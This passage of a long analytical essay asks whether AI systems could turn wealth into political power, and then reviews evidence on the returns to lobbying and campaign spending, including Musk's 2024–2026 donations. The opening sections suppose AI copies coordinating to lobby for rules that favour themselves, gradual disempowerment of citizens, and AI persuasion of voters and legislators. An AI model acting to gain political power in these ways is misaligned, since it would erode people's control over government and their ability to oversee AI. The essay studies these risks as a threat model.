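AI systems might never accumulate enough wealth to convert into political power. Copying an AI system costs little compared with raising and educating a worker, so competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them and leave them nothing to invest. Pay could stay higher until AI workers saturated the market, or for much longer if regulation kept them scarce. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves, because a growing population of copies could overwhelm people. A limit on copying would probably make each system richer.

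The second step is uncertain for AI systems, as it is for any wealthy spender. Rich people and companies have tried for centuries to change laws in their favour, and many of their campaigns have failed. But AI systems might be better at it for at least two reasons. Salib and Goldstein note that copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker, which would remove the free-rider problem. The copies also would not retire or die, which would help with a bill that takes several Congresses to pass.

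AI could also weaken people's control over government without spending anything on politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does most of the work and produces most of the tax revenue, governments will need citizens less. Whoever controls that production can then press for rules that let AI take over more of the economy. This would be a form of structural power, exercised by a new kind of investor. Governments that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison, and many of them are poorly accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil.

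This danger exists even if people own all the AI systems, but then the owners whom governments are afraid to upset are at least human and subject to human laws and voters. If AI systems owned the assets themselves, a government could depend on owners who shared none of its citizens' interests.

Another objection is that AI citizens could outvote people. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. If each copy of an AI system had a vote, a larger number of copies could elect a president and Congress, and with majorities in enough states they could amend the Constitution. This is a very strong argument against giving votes to systems that can multiply at will. It is weaker against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which does not depend on AIs voting. But AIs without votes could still influence the law, as companies do.

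### Confiscation and gradual change

Assadi's argument is strongest against outright confiscation, which frightens every owner, and much weaker against gradual legal change, because owners put up with that all the time. He concedes that property law has varied greatly between places and periods, and he describes property in the Nordic countries, which have some of the world's highest taxes, as extremely secure. If the convention survives Nordic taxes, it could also survive taxes, licences and planning rules that slowly moved wealth from people to AIs.

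The other states have not seized Alaska's wealth, but the Jones Act of 1920 requires American-built ships for cargo carried between American ports, which raises prices in Alaska and benefits shipbuilders elsewhere. This does not lead homeowners in Ohio to conclude that their houses might be seized.

Congress went much further with Native American land. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided tribal land into individual plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. Assadi describes the earlier removal of the Cherokees as a damaging breach of trust because it made other tribes doubt American promises. But the Dawes Act took land through ordinary legislation, in the name of private property, and the settlers' titles seem to have been no less secure afterwards.

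Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, doubt that AIs' need for rules would protect people, because AIs could keep agreements among themselves and exclude humans. Assadi replies that alliances mixing humans and AIs are at least as likely, and that denying AIs rights would make a division between the two more likely. This reply is reasonable if AIs own many different things and disagree about policy. AI owners would resist a general tax on wealth, for example, because they would have to pay it too. They would have much less reason to defend laws that protect farmland, clean air or pensions, which people need and AIs may not.

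Salib and Goldstein's game has a similar gap, because each side can attack or trade but cannot change the terms of trade. Suppose AIs lobbied successfully for rules that gave them 4 from each deal and people 2. After about 2,500 deals, people would still have earned more than they could have gained from an attack. In the model, they would keep trading and peace would last, even though their share had fallen from a half to a third.

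### How far the money might go

If AI systems held $10 trillion, roughly a twentieth of what American households own, and spent 0.05 per cent of it on politics each year, they would spend $5 billion annually, nearly as much as was spent on all federal lobbying in 2025. Over a two-year election cycle they would spend $10 billion, compared with the estimated $15.9 billion spent on the 2024 federal elections.

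The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. The 0.05 per cent figure matches Bombardini and Trebbi's estimate for large companies, but theirs is a share of revenue. If the $10 trillion earned 5 per cent a year, 0.05 per cent of that income would be only $250 million. An owner whose future depended on a few laws might instead spend 1 per cent of its assets each year, or $100 billion. Nobody has spent anywhere near that much on American politics, so existing studies are a poor guide to the effect it would have.

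An AI system's labour might give it more political influence than its money. If lobbying works mainly by giving allied legislators extra staff, as Hall and Deardorff argue, an AI system could offer research, draft amendments and vote counts to every friendly office at very little cost. State legislators with few staff would be especially likely to accept. Personal connections would be harder to supply, and an AI system would probably have to hire former congressional aides who already had them.

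AI systems may also be unusually good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Banning AIs from donating would not by itself stop them from asking people to donate. A system that persuaded 100,000 people to give $50 each would raise $5 million for a candidate.

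*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI systems talked to Americans before the 2024 election. A conversation with a pro-Harris system moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, a larger shift than campaign advertisements usually produce. A pro-Trump system moved likely Harris voters by only 1.5 points. Changing votes in a real campaign is harder, because the participants had agreed to take part, while a campaign has to find voters willing to talk.

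Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include that cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning, but they also found that conventional methods were much easier to expand. Newer models may be more persuasive, but an opponent could use them too. Experiments on voters are also weak evidence of whether AI could persuade the few legislators and officials who decide an obscure provision.

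## Are the measured returns caused by the money?

The case for lobbying as an investment and the worry about AI-held wealth both depend on political money causing the results that follow it. A firm that lobbies and then gets a tax break may have gotten it because of the lobbying, or may have lobbied because the break was already likely. This selection problem arises because those who spend differ from those who don't, and they choose when to spend and on whom.

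In 2013 an amendment to cut back the federal sugar programme failed in the House by only 206 votes to 221. *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the US House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2023) describes how sugar interests then sharply increased their contributions. In 2018 a similar amendment failed by 137 to 278. The difference between the two votes doesn't show that the money won over dozens of members, because the membership of the House had changed and the industry chose who got the extra money, presumably members it thought it could win or keep. A researcher who looked only at the period around 2013 could instead underestimate the money's effect, because giving rose just after the industry had looked weakest.

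Studies of whole companies have the same problem. Cooper, Gulen and Ovtchinnikov found that firms supporting more candidates earned higher returns, while Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang (2012) found that firms giving more did worse, and took this as a sign that managers were spending shareholders' money badly. In *Is Lobbying Valuable*, Yoonseok Lee and William Lincoln tried to separate the effect of lobbying from selection, and found a negative relationship between lobbying and firm value. Since these studies disagree even on whether political spending goes with better or worse performance, their results probably reflect, in large part, what kind of firm spends.

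### Close elections

When a company backs one candidate in a very close election, luck largely decides whether it ends up with an ally in office. Researchers can therefore compare companies whose candidates barely won with companies whose candidates barely lost, a method called regression discontinuity. The comparison assumes that nobody could reliably predict the winner, and that share prices quickly reflect what the result is worth to each company.

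Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) collected nearly 150,000 contributions by corporate PACs in 18,744 races for Congress, governor and state legislatures between 1980 and 2010, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017). A narrow win by a candidate a company had backed raised the company's share price by an average of 0.05 per cent, which chance could easily explain. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they say they can rule out an average effect above 0.3 per cent.

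Akey (2015), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, applied the same method to special elections, which fill seats left vacant between regular elections. He found that shares in companies that had backed the winner did 3 per cent better than shares in companies that had backed the loser. Thirteen special elections between 1998 and 2010 were decided by five points or less, and 97 firms had made 258 contributions to the candidates. In the 2013 draft, Akey estimated the gap at 1.7 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the event window and the curve he used to relate vote share to share prices. He found no gap in special elections that were not close, where investors had less to learn from the result.

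The best argument for Akey's figure is timing. A regular election settles hundreds of races on one day, often along with control of Congress, and a company may have backed candidates in dozens of them. Few other races are decided on the day of a special election. But the noise of a regular election day should make an estimate less precise without pushing it towards zero, and the larger study is precise enough to exclude 3 per cent.

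Akey's 258 contributions also provide much weaker evidence than 258 independent observations would. Companies that backed the same candidate share one result and one date, so the sample is closer to 13 observations. His curves are based on 13 victory margins, which probably helps explain why the highest estimate is four times the lowest. All but one of the races were for the House, and a 3 per cent gain for a $10 billion company would mean that a single representative was worth $300 million to it. The larger study is the better guide to what an average connection is worth.

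Part of the difference could still be real. The chair of a tax-writing committee almost never faces a close race, so neither study provides much evidence about the most useful allies. Fowler and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using betting odds on 119 Senate races, and found no significant link between changes in a candidate's odds and the share prices of companies that had backed the candidate. *The Value of Corporate Political Connections* (2018) instead examines the sudden deaths of members of Congress. Companies that had contributed to the dead member lost an average of 0.60 per cent of their value within a week. Members who die in office tend to be older and more senior than those who have just won a close race, which may be why this loss is larger than any effect Fowler and colleagues found.

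These studies measure the value of having an ally in office, but the contribution may not have created the ally. A company that supports a candidate who already agrees with it gains when she wins, and would have gained without giving. Akey thinks his estimates are too large to come from a cheque for a few thousand dollars. He treats the contribution as a sign of a wider relationship, since firms in his data spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to an incumbent. The method can also miss a real effect. If the winner is friendly to any company that might fund her next campaign, the loser's donors can gain her favour within weeks, and their share prices will hardly differ from those of the winner's donors.

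Even the null result is consistent with an excellent return. The median company in the larger study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A 0.05 per cent gain in value would be worth $500,000 to it. The 0.3 per cent gain that Fowler and colleagues could not rule out would be worth $3 million, or 800 times what it gave.

### Energy bills

Share prices do not show whether money changed a law. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, directly estimated the effect of lobbying on which policies became law in the Congress of 2007–08. She divided 445 bills into 538 policies, because provisions often move between bills. For example, a solar tax credit that failed in an energy bill became law as part of the bank bailout. She then used disclosure reports to identify which of four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables)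 had lobbied on each policy.

| Who lobbied on the policy | Policies | Share that became law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 78 | 0.0% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

These differences probably arise because companies don't spend money fighting bills that are unlikely to pass. If lobbying caused the differences, a policy would have a better chance when its opponents fought it than when everyone ignored it. The gap is even wider for the 188 policies on which all four coalitions lobbied. Of those, 22.9 per cent became law, compared with 0.6 per cent of the rest.

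To deal with this, Kang used structural estimation, which means writing down a model of how companies decide and finding the numbers that make it fit the data best. In her model each policy has some chance of passing without lobbying. Each coalition knows that chance and what the policy is worth to it, and spends until its last dollar brings one dollar of expected gain. The chance of passing is then

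*p* = (π + *F*) / (1 + *F* + *A*)

where π is the chance without lobbying, *F* is the effect of supporters' spending and *A* the effect of opponents'. Both effects grow with spending raised to the power of 0.29, so a coalition that doubles its budget increases its effect by only about 22 per cent.

On this estimate, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points on average and by 0.4 points at most. Kang writes that one group would have to spend at least $3 million to move a policy's chance by 1.2 points. Her formula implies that this figure is for a group opposing a policy that would otherwise almost certainly pass. For supporters of a policy with the average chance of about 8 per cent, $3 million adds only about 0.05 points. Lobbying still returned an average of 137 to 152 per cent after subtracting its cost, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million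 to a coalition.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that companies spend the right amount. The model infers what a policy is worth partly from how much companies lobby on it, so if executives lobby out of habit, or because their rivals do, it will overstate the policy's value. Kang could check the values against only 27 policies that authorised a stated sum of public money, mostly for renewable energy. Those sums averaged $736 million, close to the $770 million her model gives for a policy that directly affects renewables. The model does worse on policies that companies ignored. It gives them a 5.4 per cent chance of passing, but none passed, so it may not fully capture how companies choose which policies to lobby on.

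Kang also followed the 493 failed policies through the next four years. Legislators reintroduced 170 of them, and only two became law, both after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. This is some evidence against the idea that groups win by paying lobbyists for several Congresses in a row. But four years is short, and Kang's data cover only proposals that had already been introduced as bills. As she notes in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), lobbyists may have more influence on which proposals Congress considers.

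### Instruments

Economists often deal with selection by finding an instrument, something that changes how much a firm lobbies but affects the outcome only through lobbying. Chen and colleagues use the ideology of a firm's main ally in Congress to study the 2004 tax holiday. Huneeus and Kim, in *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, use changes in the value of firms' connections to politicians. When a politician a firm already knows becomes more powerful, each dollar of lobbying should achieve more, so the firm has a reason to spend that is unrelated to how well its business is doing. They conclude that lobbying distorts the size of American firms, which means it does bring business to the firms that spend on it.

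The weak point is the assumption that the instrument affects a firm's returns only through lobbying. A newly powerful ally might help the firm even if the firm did not lobby, for instance by steering contracts to the district where it has a factory. Kang thinks instruments are very difficult to find and justify in this field. She also criticises de Figueiredo and Silverman's study of university earmarks, which used instruments, for assuming that universities that do not lobby get nothing and that universities do not compete for the same money. The first assumption would make the estimated return too high.

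### Experiments on legislators

Random assignment removes the selection problem, because the researcher decides who gets lobbied. Daniel Bergan (2009) randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of a workplace smoking ban, and found that the emails substantially affected votes. The messages came from ordinary citizens, so the experiment is better evidence on grassroots pressure than on paid lobbying.

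*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that a lobbying firm ran in a state legislature. Legislators whom the lobbyist met outside a formal office were more likely to publicly support the client's policy. An earlier abstract (2017) compares them with legislators whom the lobbyist met in their offices, which would mean that the setting mattered and not only the argument. Pamela Lopez, a co-author, is a partner at a lobbying consultancy, so she had unusual access and a commercial interest in the result.

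Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, found no effect of lobbyists' expertise on legislators' positions in four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They measured positions by bill co-sponsorship and social media posts. The two papers are compatible if legislators respond to a relationship more than to information. Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory would also predict the null results, since a lobbyist can help allies do more work without changing anyone's position.

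All of these experiments tested small amounts of lobbying on state legislators, and measured what individual legislators did, not whether the law changed. No researcher has randomly assigned the kind of relationship a company builds with a committee chair by spending several million dollars over ten years.

### Small effects that pay

Lobbying can be profitable even if it barely changes the chance that a provision passes. Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying for a provision worth $500 million to it, and this raises the chance of passage by 0.3 percentage points. The expected gain is $1.5 million, which leaves an expected profit of $500,000. If the lobbying added only 0.1 points, the company would lose half its money on average, and if it added a full point, the company would get back an average of $5 for each dollar spent.

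Researchers could hardly tell these cases apart by counting which bills pass. Suppose they randomly assigned $1 million of lobbying to some policies, and 8.4 per cent of policies passed without it, as in Kang's data overall. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase of 0.3 percentage points, they would need about 134,000 policies in each group. Congress considered 538 energy policies in two years, so at that rate the experiment would take about 1,000 years.

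A bet can also be profitable without giving the company much power. The company in this example changes the outcome 3 times in 1,000. To have an even chance of changing at least one outcome, it would need to fund about 230 such campaigns, for a total of $230 million. A large company with many interests can accept those odds, but they are much less useful to an owner who needs one particular law.

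Kang's own estimates imply lower returns than the example. On her curve, spending $1 million in support of an average policy adds about 0.03 percentage points to its chance of enactment, and pays for itself only if the policy is worth about $3 billion. For a $500 million policy, the most profitable amount to spend would be only about $14,000. If her curve is roughly right, it explains much of the Tullock puzzle, because returns are high on the first few thousand dollars and very low after that.

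### Rival lobbies and missing money

Lobbying can be worth the money to a lobby yet barely change the law if opponents spend too. In Kang's data, about 20 per cent of the effects cancelled out on policies where both sides lobbied. Opponents lowered the chance of passage by 0.1 points on average, while supporters raised it by 0.02. These estimates are very uncertain, but their direction fits the idea that money is more effective at blocking laws than at passing them.

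Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) found the same pattern in the fight over the 2009 climate bill, which passed the House and died in the Senate. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying overall cut the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, more than 100 times the average effect Kang found for opponents in the previous Congress. A larger effect is plausible because the stakes in the climate fight were unusually high, but a gap that wide suggests that the estimates depend a lot on the model.

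Unreported spending distorts the estimates in both directions. If a company's disclosed contributions are a small part of what it spends on a politician, dividing its gains by those contributions overstates the return. If companies also gain influence in ways that researchers do not observe, studies of contributions will find too little of it. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and other economists found that after a company's foundation gives money to a non-profit, a donation that does not appear in lobbying reports, the non-profit becomes more likely to comment on the same proposed regulations as the company.

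The economist Marco Battaglini and his co-authors studied what happens when one of a candidate's top donors dies. The candidate becomes less likely to win later elections, and if elected, votes more with the party and works on fewer subjects. These effects seem to come from the loss of the donor's fundraising and social contacts, and the size of the donor's own gifts does not explain them. The researchers conclude that recorded donations are only a small share of what major donors contribute to political influence.

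Publication bias probably inflates the published returns, though nobody knows by how much. Small samples make the inflation worse. If a study can detect only effects of 2 per cent or more, and the true effect is 0.05 per cent, then every statistically significant estimate will be at least 40 times too large. Journals are more likely to print significant estimates than null results, and reporters are more likely to repeat a return of 22,000 per cent than one of 137 per cent. There is some pressure the other way, because a well-designed study that finds no effect is also news on a subject where people expect corruption.

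Reviews of the field don't solve the selection problem. Roscoe and Jenkins (2005) pooled more than 30 studies of contributions and votes in a meta-analysis and concluded that about a third of roll-call votes showed an effect. But most of those studies did not deal convincingly with selection, and averaging their estimates makes the result more precise without removing the bias. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2014) identifies selection and omitted variables as the main statistical obstacles. Neither that review nor Bombardini and Trebbi's *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (2020) pools its findings into a single return. *Informational Lobbying*, a narrative review on the Effective Altruism Forum, also weighs the studies one by one.

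### A study that could settle it

Better records would help most with studying statutes, where experiments are not feasible. Few legislatures collect and publish which side each interest group took on each bill. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, had to rely on Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which do. If Congress required disclosure of these positions and of the amount spent on each provision, researchers would not have to infer both from a model, as Kang did.

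For narrower decisions, a randomized experiment is possible. Between 2018 and 2020, American companies filed about 53,000 requests to exempt particular Chinese goods from tariffs, and the US Trade Representative denied about 87 per cent of them, according to the Government Accountability Office. Each request was decided separately, and the dollar value of an approval is the tariff saved. In a future round, a foundation could recruit 10,000 small applicants and pay for lobbyists for 5,000 of them, chosen at random. That would be enough to detect an increase of about two percentage points in the approval rate. Dividing the extra tariffs saved by the lobbyists' fees would give a return that could not be explained by differences between companies that choose to lobby and those that don't.

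Such an experiment would measure lobbying of an agency, and a trade office that follows the president's wishes may be easier or harder to influence than a congressional committee. It would also be hard to arrange, because a company that believes lobbying works would hire its own lobbyist if it lost the draw, and most lobbying firms have little reason to help produce a result that might put off their clients.

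## Can the very rich win elections by spending?

Lobbyists have to work with whoever holds office. A rich person may prefer to choose who holds it, either by running or by paying to elect someone else.

### Why spending and winning go together

Candidates who spend more usually win. CBS News' *Conservative donors injected record cash into the midterms* (2026) cites researchers who tracked thousands of House races since 2000 and found a significant relationship between campaign spending and the probability of winning. But a well-known, capable challenger attracts both votes and donations, so she would spend more and win more votes than a weak one even if advertising did nothing. Some donors also give to whoever looks likely to win.

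Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, avoided this problem by studying House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Suppose a challenger spends $200,000 and gets 42 per cent of the vote. Two years later she spends $400,000 against the same incumbent and gets 43 per cent. She and her district have hardly changed, so the extra $200,000 seems to be worth about one point. A researcher who instead compared her first campaign with that of a different challenger, who spent $400,000 and got 48 per cent, would attribute six points to the extra money.

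With this method, Levitt found that challenger spending had roughly a tenth of the effect earlier researchers had estimated, and that spending by either side had an extremely small effect. In *Freakonomics* (2005), he and Stephen Dubner wrote that a winner who halved his spending would lose only about 1 per cent of the vote, and that a loser who doubled his would gain about the same.

Repeat challengers are not typical, though. Voters already know them by the second race, partly from advertising in the first, so they are a poor guide to what money does for an unknown candidate. Candidates also spend more when they are in trouble. An incumbent hit by a scandal between the two races will probably spend more and still lose votes, which will make the spending look ineffective.

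Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes*, used instruments for spending, including the challenger's personal wealth, and found a much larger effect. He estimated that in an average Senate race the incumbent's spending advantage raised the incumbent's share of the vote by 6 per cent, which would be enough to decide many races. The estimate depends on the assumption that a challenger's wealth affects votes only through spending, but some voters may dislike or admire rich candidates.

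A candidate probably needs some minimum amount of money to win. The Institute for Free Speech (2009), an advocacy group that opposes limits on political money, counted more than 5,000 House challengers in general elections between 1972 and 2006. About half spent less than $100,000, and only one of those won. Candidates with no chance of winning also struggle to raise $100,000, so more money wouldn't have made most of them win. Still, the count is consistent with the first dollars a candidate spends having a large effect.

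### Advertising

Television offers a more direct measure, because American campaigns buy advertising by media market, a group of counties that receive the same stations. Neighbouring counties with similar voters can see very different amounts of political advertising if they are in different markets. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) compared such neighbours during the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns in *Political Advertising and Election Results*. Where one party's advertising advantage was one standard deviation larger (a measure of how much places typically differ), its lead in the vote was about 0.5 percentage points larger. Total turnout hardly changed.

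Half a point rarely decides a presidential election, though it would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended the comparison to races for Congress, governor, attorney general and state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. Advertising had much larger effects in these races than in presidential ones, probably because few voters have an opinion about a candidate for an office like state treasurer before they see an advertisement.

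Spenkuch and Toniatti think advertising changes which party's supporters turn out, while Sides and colleagues think it mostly changes people's minds. Winning over an opponent's voter helps a campaign more than turning out one more supporter, because it moves the margin by two votes instead of one.

Party loyalty limits both effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. The average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels. A rich donor should therefore get more votes for his money in a primary or an obscure race than in a prominent Senate election, though the largest sums usually go to prominent races.

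### Candidates who pay for themselves

Self-financed candidates help to separate the effect of spending from the effect of being popular, because a candidate with $10 million of her own can spend it without having the supporters she would need to raise that much from donors.

Jennifer Steen (2006), in *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections*, found that candidates benefited less from spending their own money than from spending money they had raised. In *Does Money Buy Votes?*, a study of candidates for governor between 1998 and 2008, Adam Brown (2013) similarly found that money from donors was associated with more votes, while candidates' own money made little difference. This is probably partly because fundraising also brings volunteers, endorsements and local contacts. But these comparisons may understate the effect of money, because many self-financers are newcomers who could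 not have raised much from anyone else and would have done even worse without their fortunes.

Bloomberg's run for president in 2020 shows how far money can take a candidate in a primary. He spent about a billion dollars. He entered in late November 2019, and by mid-February his support in national polls had risen from about 3 per cent to about 16. He then did badly in his first debate. On Super Tuesday, when 14 states voted, he won only the caucuses in American Samoa, and he withdrew the next day with a few dozen of nearly 4,000 delegates.

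Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, did something similar in California in 2026. He spent $216 million of his own money running for governor as a Democrat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Tom Steyer's $216-million gubernatorial bid failed* (2026). His support rose from 1 per cent of voters shortly before he entered the race to 19 per cent by late May. California puts all candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election, whatever their party. Steyer came third, just over 200,000 votes behind the Republican Steve Hilton, out of more than 9 million cast.

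Steyer received more than 1.9 million votes, so he paid at most $114 for each. At that price, the 200,000 votes he lacked would have cost about $23 million, roughly a tenth of what he had already spent. He probably could not have won them so cheaply. Sheri Sadler, who bought advertising for his 2020 presidential campaign, thought he had reached a ceiling because voters who see too many advertisements start to feel that the candidate is buying their votes.

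Other factors also hurt Steyer. He said that Chevron, Meta and other companies had spent $55 million against him, according to Fox News' *Billionare Tom Steyer ends California governor campaign after falling short*. Weigel (2026), in *Why Democrats rejected ‘class traitor’ Steyer in California*, points to Democrats' fear that their crowded field would let two Republicans take both places in the general election. Many Democrats settled on Xavier Becerra, a former health secretary, once polls showed he was the safest choice. Weigel calls Steyer the least successful self-funding candidate in modern American history because he spent $558 million over two campaigns, although there is a good case that Bloomberg was less successful.

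Money seems to help more in winning a nomination than in winning the office. Meg Whitman, a former head of eBay, won the Republican nomination for governor of California in 2010 but lost the election after spending $144 million of her own money. In 2026 two billionaires, Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio and Rick Jackson in Georgia, won Republican nominations for governor and lost in November. Ramaswamy had put in about $36 million, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026). Smaller self-funders do not reliably do better. In California's June primary, candidates for insurance commissioner and the state tax board who had each put in more than half a million dollars were trailing the morning after the vote, according to *Five things to know about California's election* (CalMatters, 2026).

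Some very rich candidates who fund their own campaigns do win. J.B. Pritzker, a Hyatt hotel heir, spent about $170 million of his own money in 2018 and became governor of Illinois. He was a Democrat running in a Democratic state in a good year for the party, and he beat Bruce Rauner, an incumbent who was also very rich.

Worldwide, billionaires who run for office usually win. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, in *Billionaire Politicians*, studied the careers of 2,072 people on the Forbes list of billionaires and found that 242 of them, or 11.7 per cent, had sought or held a formal political office. All but eight of the 242 had obtained one. Billionaires won 158, or 80 per cent, of the 198 direct elections they contested.

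A billionaire who decided to run tomorrow would probably have a lower chance of winning than this. Krcmaric and colleagues count each term as a separate office, so their total includes people running for re-election, who usually win anywhere. Billionaires also enter politics at much higher rates in autocracies, where some elections are not very competitive, and those who expect to lose can choose not to run. Krcmaric and colleagues attribute some of the success to campaign money, but also mention that many billionaires own media companies. Silvio Berlusconi, who became prime minister of Italy three times, owned its largest private television group.

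Only 3.7 per cent of American billionaires have sought or held office. Krcmaric and colleagues suspect that the rich in democracies have less need to, because they can influence politics in less visible ways and do not have to protect their property from the state.

### Elon Musk from 2024 to 2026

Musk was born in South Africa and cannot become president, so he has paid for other people's campaigns. In 2024 he spent at least $288 million helping Donald Trump and other Republicans, according to Világgazdaság's *Elon Musk ezzel végleg szakít Trumppal?* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on The New York Times and the Financial Times. Trump won, and for several months in 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created to cut federal spending and staff.

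It is doubtful that Musk's money elected Trump. Between 2020 and 2024 the national margin moved about six points towards Trump, from a Democratic lead of 4.5 to a Republican lead of 1.5. In Pennsylvania, where Musk concentrated his efforts, it moved about three. Kamala Harris and her allies also spent heavily there, so the two sides' money may have largely cancelled out, or hers may have worked better. Local advertising cannot have caused the swing in states that neither side contested.

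Musk's spending more plausibly explains his job than it explains Trump's victory. Trump could value Musk's support without knowing whether it had changed the result, and the sums made it hard to overlook. But a job did not require spending on that scale. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that the billionaires Trump chose to run NASA and serve as deputy defence secretary had spent far less. Musk's spending also did not give him control over legislation. In June 2025 he publicly attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill, but Congress passed it within a month. The law ended the tax credit for people who buy electric cars, including Teslas.

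In April 2025 Elon Musk backed the conservative candidate for a Wisconsin Supreme Court seat that would decide whether liberals kept their majority. Estimates of his spending differ widely. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026) gives more than $21 million for Musk-backed groups, while El Cronista (2026) gives about $47 million for his super PAC alone. The conservative lost by 10 points. In 2023, without Musk's involvement, a conservative had lost a race for the same court by 11. Liberal donors spent heavily in both years, so it is hard to tell whether Musk's money influenced any voters, but the larger turnout in 2025 didn't help his side much.

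In May 2025 Musk said that he would do "a lot less" political spending. Instead he became the largest donor of the 2026 midterms, and there are three main counts of what he gave:

- $445.6 million, from federal records up to 14 October, including money from a non-profit that he controls, as Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, reports.
- $474 million, which adds donations that appear in state and tax filings.
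- $486 million, from the federal reports due on 3 December, which include another $41 million from the last days of the campaign. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) carried this figure that evening, before every committee had reported.

The state money in the second count seems to be missing from the third, so the full total probably exceeds $500 million.

About $224 million of the $474 million went to Texas, most of it to help Ken Paxton in the Senate race. The Democrat, James Talarico, beat him by 55.1 per cent to 43. Musk also gave $5 million to the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who lost as well. Of the 40 candidates Musk backed with at least $100,000, two won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). His super PAC had spent only $640,000 on the two winners.

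Musk said in November that he felt "pretty foolish" about having spent so much. He said he had wanted Republicans to hold the Senate in 2029, so that a Democratic president elected in 2028 would not have a majority in both chambers. Democrats ended up with 56 of the 100 seats. Musk had put almost half his money into a single seat. Even if Paxton had won, Republicans would have needed five more seats to reach 50, where the vice-president's tie-breaking vote would have given them control.

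### Why the losses do not settle the question

Musk's two wins out of 40 do not prove that money is useless, because he did not choose his candidates at random. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reported that he gave more than $276 million between July and early October to try to save threatened Republican majorities. Safe candidates did not need his money, so he mostly backed people in danger of losing, which lowered his win rate.

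The count also depends on what qualifies as support. El Cronista found 106 congressional races in which a candidate had help from Musk or from any group he funded. By the morning after the election, Republicans had won at least 19 of those and lost 44, with the rest undecided. That is a much better record than two out of 40, mainly because it includes candidates who got little help and were never at much risk of losing.

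The 40 races were not 40 separate tests either, because one national swing can defeat dozens of candidates at once, whatever their donors do. Prices were rising, the war with Iran was unpopular and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Democrats gained nine Senate seats, their best midterm result since 1958, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, el multimillonario que apoyó a Donald Trump* (2026). They even won a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points and where Musk spent far less than in Texas.

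Musk suggested that Republicans might have done much worse without his money. Nobody can rule this out, and Paxton's 12-point loss is compatible with an effect of several points, but the effect can't have been enormous. The AI persuasion researchers Zhongren Chen and Joshua Kalla estimate that conventional campaigning costs about $100 per persuaded voter. At that price, $215 million would have won Paxton more than 2 million votes. If 10 million people voted, that would have moved the margin by at least 20 points, so without Musk he would have lost by more than 30. No Republican Senate nominee in Texas has come close to losing that badly in decades. The price per vote must have been several times higher, probably because advertising in the race had already passed $500 million.

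Musk's money also bought less advertising per dollar than Talarico's. In the 60 days before a general election, federal law entitles candidates to a television station's lowest advertising rate, while super PACs pay the market price, which can be several times higher in a crowded race. Talarico raised $64 million for his own campaign in the third quarter, compared with $18 million for Paxton. Outside groups supporting Paxton made up much of the difference by spending about $239 million on advertising, but comparing total dollars would exaggerate how many advertisements they bought.

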